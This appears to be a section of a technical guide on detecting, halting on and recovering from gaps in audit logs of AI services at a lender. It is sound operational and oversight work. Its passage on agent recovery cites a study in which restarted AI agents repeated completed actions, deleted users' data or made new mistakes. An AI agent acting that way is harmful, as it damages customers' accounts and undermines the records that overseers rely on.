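OpenAI had a longer gap in the audit log of its API Platform, which developers use to build on its models. OpenAI (2026) explains that engineers split a large service into smaller ones in November 2025 and misconfigured a value that one of them needed to publish audit events. The affected parts of the platform dropped events for about three months. The losses covered 18 types of administrative event, such as creating an API key or removing a user, but not prompts and answers. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of records. It discovered the gap on 19 February 2026 because a customer reported it.

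Engineers deployed a fix 2 hours and 17 minutes after opening the incident, but they could restore only some of the records. Details of who had performed each action, including the IP address, were lost. The engineers found messages showing that writes had failed, so a halt rule could have fired if the software had passed those errors on. OpenAI has since changed the software so that it reports these errors.

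UiPath, which sells automation software, lost AI prompt logs for some European customers for more than two days in August 2026. Pingoru's *AI Trust Layer prompt log gap in EU region* (2026) reproduces UiPath's account, in which a configuration change sent log uploads to an address that returned errors. The software did not retry the uploads and silently dropped the records. A halt rule would have stopped the service almost at once if the service had waited for each upload. An automated alert went off after 14 minutes, but staff did not open an incident call until 51 hours later, after a customer had complained.

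Customers or outside researchers helped expose the gaps at Copilot, OpenAI and UiPath. The lender can't count on similar help, because its borrowers never see its audit log. Without its own checks, it may learn of a gap only when a dispute arises.

### Sequence numbers

The most precise method is to number every request and look for missing numbers:

1. The gateway gives each request a number when it arrives, before the model runs. Each server has its own series.
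2. The logging software copies the number into the record.
3. A separate program reads the central log and lists the numbers that are missing from each series.
4. The program allows five minutes for late records and then searches the server's spool. If the number isn't there either, it raises an alarm.

The numbering must happen outside the logging software. Otherwise, a record that the software never created would not leave a hole in the series.

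A numbered series, like the hash chain in Shaw's tests, doesn't reveal the loss of its last records. Each server should therefore report its latest number every minute over a separate connection. It should also start a new series after a restart.

### Test records

A program can also send artificial requests through the service and check that their records appear in central storage. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes researchers doing this by hand with Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In August 2025, they created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, only two types of event had appeared in the log. They waited 24 hours for late records, but four documented types were still missing, including the one for changes to an agent's login settings.

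Microsoft fixed all four by October, but in later tests two of them appeared only occasionally or not at all. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce the problem. A single successful test is not enough, so the lender should keep testing, especially after each software update.

Every minute, the lender's program could ask the assistant a question, submit an application from a fictitious person and change the details of a test account. It would then search central storage for the three records and check every field. All three should be clearly labelled as tests, so that nobody pays out a loan to the fictitious applicant. The requests should also vary, because Copilot's gap appeared only with certain wording, though no set of tests can cover everything customers might ask.

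### Comparing requests with records

The lender can count requests at a point that does not depend on logging, such as the load balancer that distributes them among servers, and compare the total with the number of log records for the same period, using each request's arrival time for both counts. The total should leave out requests that the service rejected. Otherwise, an outsider could make the log appear to have failed by sending thousands of malformed requests.

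For the agent, the lender can do better by checking the payments database for operation numbers that are missing from the log. This also catches account changes made by software that bypasses the gateway, which a check of request numbers would miss.

Late records are the main difficulty because they can look like lost ones. During delays in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned users of its Compliance API that some data might seem to be missing but would appear later. If the lender's comparison ignored records still in the spool, every interruption of the central log would look like a loss.

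### An alarm when records stop

An alarm on falling volume is easy to add, but it needs to track each type of record separately. The agent produces only 2% of the lender's records, so losing all of them would look like ordinary variation in the total, while the agent's own count would fall to zero. At one change a second, even 30 seconds without a record would be very suspicious. After its incident, OpenAI added monitoring for unexpected drops in each type of event.

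This works badly for rare events. If managers change the agent's permissions twice a month, two weeks without a record is normal. The lender needs test records to find out whether logging for those changes still works.

### Monitoring from outside the pipeline

All of these checks can fail along with the log if they share its machines, credentials or network. At Cloudflare, the overload was so severe that staff could not use the affected systems normally. The lender should run its checks on separate systems and send alarms by a route outside the logging pipeline.

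The checking program also needs to be monitored. It can send a short signal every minute to an outside service, which calls the lender's staff if three in a row fail to arrive. The lender should also store the alarm history outside the main log.

### A 1% loss at the lender

Suppose that at 10:00 the lender starts losing 1% of its records at random. It loses one record every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. The delays below assume average traffic and allow five minutes for late records.

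| Method and setting | Delay before the alarm | Records lost by then | Likely causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers, with an alarm for any missing number | About 5 minutes | 150 | Server restarts and cancelled requests |
| Comparing counts every five minutes, with an alarm if more than 0.2% are missing | 6 to 11 minutes | 180 to 330 | Retries counted twice and late records |
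| One test record a minute for each function, with an alarm if any is missing | 28 minutes in half of cases, and up to 105 minutes in 95% | 840 to 3,150 | A slow search index or a fault in the test program |
| Falling volume, with an alarm at 30% below normal | No alarm | Not applicable | Public holidays and faults that keep customers away |
| Outside monitoring of the checks | No alarm, because the checks are still running | Not applicable | A network fault between the lender and the outside service |

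Test records are slow to reveal a random 1% loss because each has only a 1% chance of being lost. If the lender waited for two tests in a row to fail for the same function, it would have fewer false alarms but would take more than two days on average to detect the loss.

Making the volume alarm more sensitive doesn't help either. A five-minute period contains about 15,000 requests, and chance alone moves that number by about 0.8% in a typical period. A threshold 1% below normal would cause about 32 false alarms a day, even if customers' habits never changed.

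Real losses are often easier to find because they are concentrated in one place. OpenAI lost particular types of event, and UiPath lost the prompt logs of particular customers. If half of the agent's records disappeared, the lender would lose only 1% of its total records, but an alarm on the agent's own record volume would go off within minutes, and about half the tests of the agent would fail.

Detection can also take much longer than the times in the table. Twilio (2026), a communications company, reported on 21 July that its monitoring had detected a possible loss of audit data going back to 15 July.

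### What PCI DSS and NIS2 require

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. It would cover the lender if, for example, the lender processed loan repayments by card. Requirement 10.7.2 obliges these organisations to detect failures of critical security controls, raise an alert and deal with the failures "promptly". The controls include audit logging and the mechanisms for reviewing audit logs. The requirement has applied to all covered organisations since 31 March 2025.

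Under requirement 10.7.3, an organisation must also restore the control, document the cause and the exact start and end of the failure, address any security problems that arose during it, and prevent the cause from recurring. Neither requirement obliges the organisation to halt its service or sets a specific time limit for "promptly".

Under the standard's guidance, a control has failed if it is "not functioning in its intended manner", which should include a log that loses 1% of its records. But an assessor mainly checks that the organisation has a process for detecting failures and that a failure produces an alert, so an organisation that can detect a crashed log collector but not the silent loss of records might well pass.

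The EU's implementing regulation for NIS2, its general cybersecurity directive, is more specific about monitoring. It covers cloud, data-centre and managed service providers, among others. It doesn't cover lenders, and a bank has its own duty under DORA to detect logging failures, but it may well cover the companies that host the lender's log. The annex on EUR-Lex contains these provisions:

- Logs must, where appropriate, include the starting, stopping and pausing of the logs themselves.
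- Companies must set alarm thresholds where appropriate, and ensure a timely response by qualified people.
- They must keep a list of everything they log and make their logging and monitoring systems redundant.
- They must monitor the availability of those systems independently of the systems being monitored.

The list is particularly useful because an operator can't notice that a system has stopped sending records unless it knows which systems should be sending them. The word "availability" is a weak point, because OpenAI's audit log could have been available for all three months even though one service was not writing to it. The annex does not require companies to compare requests with records, and its logging provisions contain no halt rule.

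### Which signals should halt the service

A signal that halts a service automatically must rarely give false alarms, because serious record loss is much less common than the harmless events that resemble it. If a volume alarm went off falsely once a week and the lender lost records once a year, 52 of 53 automatic halts would be mistakes.

Whether to halt also depends on the share of records being lost. The lender estimated earlier that an unrecorded account change has an expected cost of €2.00 and a refused change costs €0.50. If only some records are missing, the expected cost per change falls in proportion, so refusing changes is cheaper only when more than 25% of records are missing. For credit scoring, where an unrecorded score costs €0.75 and waiting costs €0.10, the threshold is about 13%. Losing a random 1% of records costs about €0.02 per account change, which doesn't justify a halt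 unless the law requires one.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The gateway can't confirm the record of an account change in time | Refuse that change automatically |
| Test writes to the spool fail three times in a row | Move the affected function to a more restricted state automatically |
| In two consecutive checks, more than 25% of account changes have no record in the central log or the spool | Restrict the agent automatically |
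| One account change has no record anywhere | Call a person immediately |
| Fewer records are missing than the function's threshold | Call a person |
| A test record is missing or incomplete | Call a person and send more tests |
| The volume of records falls unexpectedly | Call a person |
| The checking program stops sending its signal | Call a person |

A single account change missing from the log warrants an immediate call because the loss may not be random. A thief who can delete selected records would remove only the ones that show the theft, so the percentage of missing records would stay tiny. A program that measures only that percentage would treat the loss as a minor fault, so a person has to check which changes are missing.

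The service should not halt just because the checking program stops reporting, since every outage of the checking program would then stop the service too. If the checking program were also available 99.9% of the time and failed independently, the lender's downtime under a full halt rule would rise from about 88 minutes a month to 131.

Calling a person is useless if nobody acts on the call, as UiPath's 51-hour delay shows. For alarms about the agent, the lender could call a second person after 30 minutes and restrict the agent automatically after an hour without a response. The lender doesn't know whether a 1% loss is harmless until somebody has investigated it, although refusing every change is far too disruptive a response if it is.

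## Running the outage, restoring service and testing the rule

By the time a person answers an alarm about the audit log, the software has usually moved the affected functions to a safer state. Staff still have to find the cause, deal with work the service had begun and later account for the missing records. dc-tec's *Audit request and response failures*, a guide for OpenBao (an open-source relative of HashiCorp Vault), treats such a failure as a risk to evidence as well as availability. Staff who think only about availability tend to restart everything, which can destroy records still held in memory and evidence of who caused the failure.

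### The procedure in order

1. **Confirm the failure.** Send a test request to each function and look for its record in the spool and the central log. Note when errors first appeared, because the gap may have begun well before the alarm.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Before anyone restarts or deletes anything, copy the spool, the error messages, the recent configuration changes and the list of signed-in staff. Keep the copies under credentials that the repair team doesn't hold.
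3. **Switch state.** Check that each function is in the right state, and switch it by hand if the loss was silent. The agent should not wait for step 2, so one person can restrict it while another copies the evidence.
4. **Finish or stop work in progress.** Give account changes already under way two minutes to finish, then list the unfinished ones.
5. **Tell people.** Customers need to know whether their request took effect. The heads of compliance, data protection and fraud need to know which functions are affected and since when.
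6. **Repair the log.** Restore one reliable sink before changing any other, as dc-tec advises.
7. **Restart.** Send new test requests, check every field of their records in central storage, and bring the functions back one at a time, with the agent last.

Most log failures are accidents, but staff should suspect sabotage if someone recently changed the log settings, if unrelated sinks failed together, or if unusual account changes came just before the failure. In that case the agent should stay restricted, and the lender should replace the log's credentials before step 7.

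For step 5, Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, which covers the company's work after two global outages in 2025, describes updating customers at fixed intervals, such as every 30 or 60 minutes, even when there is nothing new to report. If the lender is a bank and the outage counts as a major incident that affects customers' financial interests, DORA also requires the bank to inform them without undue delay (EUR-Lex).

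Staff should keep the incident open even after the errors stop. dc-tec closes it only after someone has identified the failed sink and confirmed that logging works, since even one failed write leaves a gap in the evidence.

### An agent interrupted halfway

A database can halt cleanly because it can undo unfinished work. Where a complete audit trail matters more than availability, the US defence rule for SQL Server that STIG Viewer (2025) reproduces calls for an immediate shutdown that rolls back every transaction in progress. An agent's actions in other systems don't roll back when the agent stops, so an abrupt halt can leave a borrower with the old payment route closed and no new one.

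Staff can use the gateway's operation numbers to check in the payments database whether a change took effect. Until they have checked, they should treat the outcome as unknown. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, does not count a timeout or a dead process as evidence that nothing happened, and it never automatically repeats an action whose outcome is unknown.

Restarting the agent and letting the model work out what remains to be done can cause harm. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often this happens by examining recorded runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated applications, where an agent's code had failed after some of its changes had taken effect. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery, or about 25% after weighting for how they drew the sample. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries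 repeated something the agent had already done. The others deleted users' data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the cases involved shopping, and some of the new mistakes might have happened without any interruption, so the rate may not carry over to bank accounts, but it is still far too high for an unattended restart.

The lender's gateway should issue the operation numbers that prevent duplicates, and it should keep the same number for every attempt at a change. In the study's small pilot with one model, numbers supplied by the model did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new number when it tried again. Recognising repeats by their content would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but in 30 cases it would also have matched changes that the task required.

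Recovery software helps but doesn't remove the need to check. *Atomix* (2026) describes a layer that retries failed calls, removes duplicates and reverses actions where it can. At the highest fault rate in its main test, 57% of 30 simulated retail tasks ended cleanly, compared with 0% to 7% for six of the seven alternatives. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that undoing steps in the wrong order can cause new side effects, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the corrective action can itself fail.

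A simple program, rather than the model, should therefore check the payments database. The program can resolve changes that took effect completely or not at all, but an employee should decide what to do with a partial change, normally before the next payment is due. If the lender needs to replay the agent's work, *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends feeding the agent the logged model outputs and tool responses up to the point of failure, because a model that runs the task again may choose different steps.

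### Who may override a halt

Some halts will do more harm than the logging gap they prevent, so someone must be able to lift them. At the lender, that should be the manager responsible for the function, with the agreement of a second person from compliance or security. Neither person should be involved in repairing the log or have a bonus that depends on loan volume. Nobody inside the company can override a legal prohibition or the provider's instructions.

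Each override should cover one function and expire automatically. Reasonable starting limits are one hour for the agent, four hours for credit scoring and 24 hours for the assistant. A more senior manager should approve any renewal. Nobody should override the agent's halt while sabotage remains possible.

The record of the override can't depend on the log that has failed. In SQL Server, for example, when an administrator uses single-user mode to get past an audit shutdown, the database records the bypass in its separate error log, according to Microsoft's *SQL Server Audit (Database Engine)*. The lender could issue each override as a signed file containing a number, the function, the reason, both managers' names and an expiry time. The gateway would copy the file to the backup log and add the override's number to every record made under it. If the backup log is down too, the managers can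 sign a paper form and email a photograph of it to the external auditor, whose mail server gives it an independent timestamp.

The override must also work when other systems have failed. During an outage in June 2025, Cloudflare could not use an emergency disconnect override because the override relied on the storage service that had failed (Cloudflare, 2025).

### When repairing the log needs the log

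A strict halt rule can block its own repair. A blocked Vault server can't add a new sink. HashiCorp's *Recover from a blocked audit scenario while using local syslog socket* shows that the server also rejects a command to disable the broken one, returning only "internal error".

HashiCorp says that in an emergency, administrators can start a simple program that listens where the system log should be. Vault can then write its records and resume work, but those records will be lost without warning unless staff save what the program receives. HashiCorp tells administrators to consult their security team before doing this.

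Staff can also be unable to sign in. During Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, the customer dashboard was mostly working, but most users could not log in because a check on the login page was down (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare's own engineers were similarly vulnerable because they reached their repair tools through the company's products. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, and those routes reached few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

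The logging failure could block the lender's repairs in several ways. The new credential for the central log might be stored on a Vault server that has halted. The deployment tool might be unable to install a fix without first writing an audit record. The same rule might also have stopped the in-house AI agent that an engineer normally uses to diagnose faults.

The remedy is an emergency account that lets administrators reach the log servers without the model, the log or the normal sign-in. Two people should have to open it together, and a separate machine should record everything they type. Letting administrators skip logging during an outage would be simpler, but it would give a dishonest administrator a reason to break the log.

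### Accounting for the gap

Once the log works again, staff need to establish which records are late, which they can rebuild and which are gone.

1. Import a copy of the spool in the order of each server's request numbers. Keep the original time of each event and add the time of import.
2. Remove duplicates, which arise when the central log saved a record but its confirmation never arrived. Match them by record number, not by content, because two customers may ask exactly the same question. If two records have the same number and different content, keep both and investigate.
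3. List the missing numbers and rebuild what other systems can supply. The gateway has the time, customer and function. The payments database has the account change and its operation number, and the loan system has the applicant's data and the score. The model supplier's bill shows roughly how much text the model produced, but not what it was.
4. Add the rebuilt records to the end of the log as new entries, each labelled with its sources. Inserting them among the old ones would break the hash chain and look like tampering.
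5. Write a placeholder for every request that remains unknown.
6. Write a gap statement, and have someone who took no part in the repair sign it.

Staff may want an AI model to help match records from different systems. US government guidance from August 2026 treats AI output as derived data rather than an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. The guidance advises agencies to preserve the link to the original record so that others can review and challenge the result. Staff should never log a model's guess at what the assistant told a customer as the assistant's actual answer.

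DORA makes some of this work compulsory for a bank. Under Article 12(7), a bank recovering from an incident must carry out the checks and reconciliations needed to keep its data accurate. Article 11(8) requires it to keep "readily accessible records of activities before and during disruption events" when it activates its continuity or recovery plans. A bank that activates such a plan because its log is down therefore needs a working backup log.

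### A six-hour outage at the lender

Suppose the lender's central log fails at 08:00 and returns at 14:00. If the spool is healthy, credit scoring and the assistant run all day and write about 21 GB to it, well within its 100 GB capacity. The agent accepts changes until it reaches its 15-minute limit and then refuses them.

At 14:00 the lender should forward the agent's 900 waiting records first, because sending them takes only seconds. The agent can accept changes again at 14:10, after ten minutes without a fault. If all three functions shared one queue, new account changes would wait behind the assistant's backlog, and the agent would soon be restricted again. The rest of the spool clears in just under three hours if the central log accepts 3 MB a second.

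Now suppose the lender kept the central log and the spool on the same storage unit, despite the advice to separate them, and staff can't recover the spool. The gateway refuses every account change from 08:00. Credit applications wait in a queue until 10:10, when two managers use a four-hour override so that new applications can be scored and recorded in the backup log. The provider's instructions allow this. The assistant answers only general questions. The spool held up to a minute of records that had not yet reached the central log. The agent's records survive because the lender keeps a second copy on another machine, but the rest are lost.

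| | Healthy spool | No spool |
|---|---|---|
| Account changes refused | 21,300 | 22,200 |
| Credit applications delayed | None | 31,200 |
| Scores with only a backup record | None | 57,600 |
| Questions with only a backup record | None | 999,000 |
| Requests answered with no record at all | None | Up to 240 scores and 2,700 answers |
| Main work afterwards | Import 1,059,300 records and check 900 account changes | Rebuild, review and write a gap statement |

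Restricting the agent costs about €10,650 even with a healthy spool, assuming an illustrative €0.50 for each refused change. The lender could avoid nearly all of that cost by letting fraud staff read the spool directly.

Without the spool, the gap statement might look like this. The outcomes for individual records are invented.

| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period | 07:59 to 14:10 on 14 March 2028 |
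| Cause | One storage unit held both the central log and the spool, and it failed |
| Account changes | 20 were under way at 08:00. The payments database shows that 17 took effect, and staff cancelled the other 3 |
| Credit scores | 57,600 have backup records. Of 240 with no record, staff rebuilt 236 from the loan system, and 4 remain unknown |
| Assistant | 999,000 questions have backup records without the text. A further 2,700 answers have no record, and the lender can't rebuild their text |
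| Override | Number 7, credit scoring only, 10:10 to 14:10, with both managers' names |
| Prevention | Separate storage for the spool, with a date and a responsible person |
| Signature | Head of compliance |

The backup records are more useful for credit scores than for answers, because staff can rebuild an application and its score from the loan system, compute the hash and compare it with the one in the backup record. A match confirms that the rebuilt version is exact, provided the service always hashes the same fields in the same format. The 236 scores without a backup record cannot be checked this way, so the statement should call them rebuilt rather than confirmed.

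### Decisions to review or repeat

Most decisions made while the spool was working need no review, because their records are complete even though they arrived late. The 900 account changes are an exception, because nobody was watching when the agent made them. Fraud staff should review them before the next loan payments go out.

Without the spool, the lender should rescore all 57,600 applications from the override and the 236 that staff rebuilt, this time with full logging. Clearing the queue takes about two hours, and rescoring at four extra applications a second then takes about four more. The lender should start with refusals, then move to approvals it hasn't yet paid out, since it can still change both. If the new score would alter the decision, a loan officer should review the case. The four unknown applicants may have to apply again, and the lender should contact them rather than wait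 for a complaint.

The lender can't recover the assistant's lost answers by asking the same questions again, so it can write to the signed-in customers among the 2,700, explain that it has no copy of their conversations, and offer to confirm anything they plan to rely on. If a model update or a faulty data feed overlapped with the gap, staff should review every decision it could have affected, including those with complete records.

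### Tests an operator or auditor can run

DORA requires banks to test their response and recovery plans at least once a year, including the switch to backup systems. The five tests below check the lender's own rule. Staff should run them on a copy of the service first, then repeat them on the live service at a quiet hour, because the copy often has different disks and credentials.

| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
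|---|---|---|
| Fill the disk. Write a dummy file until the assistant's share of the spool is over 80% full | Only the assistant becomes restricted, within about 15 seconds | Disk readings and the state history of all three functions |
| Make a sink hang. Pause the central log's collector without closing its connections, then do the same to the spool disk | With the collector paused, answers are no slower and the service starts spooling in about 75 seconds. With the disk paused, the gateway gives up after 250 milliseconds and refuses account changes | Response times before and during the test, and the times of each state change |
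| Revoke the credential that forwards records | Records collect in the spool, staff install a new credential by the emergency route, and every record arrives | Times of the alarm and the replacement, and the request numbers sent and received |
| Drop 1% of records for ten minutes. Put a test program in front of the central log that confirms every record but sets one in 100 aside | An alarm in about five minutes, a call to a person for any missing account change, and no automatic halt | The test program's list of about 300 records, and the lender's own list of missing numbers |
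| Fail both sinks at once. Cut off the central log and the spool, then the backup log | All functions become restricted, then halt. The fixed page works, and restarting a server does not lift the halt | Backup records, a screenshot of the page, and the name of the person who approved the restart |

In the 1% test, the program must keep the records it sets aside so that staff can import them afterwards. An auditor with time for only one test should probably choose this one, because every component reports success, while the other four tests produce an error or a delay that ordinary monitoring may catch.

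Staff should repeat the tests after software updates, which can change how a product responds to a failed write. Microsoft reports that some servers running SQL Server 2016 or 2017 with an older audit mode began shutting down with an audit error after administrators installed a service pack. The error message includes advice to disable auditing if the problem persists, so an engineer who follows it could end up with a working database but no audit log.

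Past outages are evidence too. The PCI Security Standards Council tells assessors to examine the records organisations must keep of earlier failures. If the lender has had an outage but can't produce such a record, its written procedure is weak evidence that the rule works.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Staff restart the servers before copying the evidence | The last seconds of records are missing, and nobody can establish the cause |
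| The agent resumes unfinished work by itself | The payments database has two operation numbers for one customer's request |
| An override has no expiry time | Backup records continue for days after the repair |
| Staff import the spool with the time of import as the time of the event | Thousands of requests appear to have happened just after 14:00 |
| Staff remove duplicates by content | The log has fewer requests than the gateway counted, and the missing ones are short, common questions |
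| A temporary listener stays in place after the repair | The service reports no errors, but no new records reach central storage |
| The gap statement begins at the alarm | Request numbers are missing from before the stated start |
| Nobody has tested the backup log | Its first real entries have empty fields |
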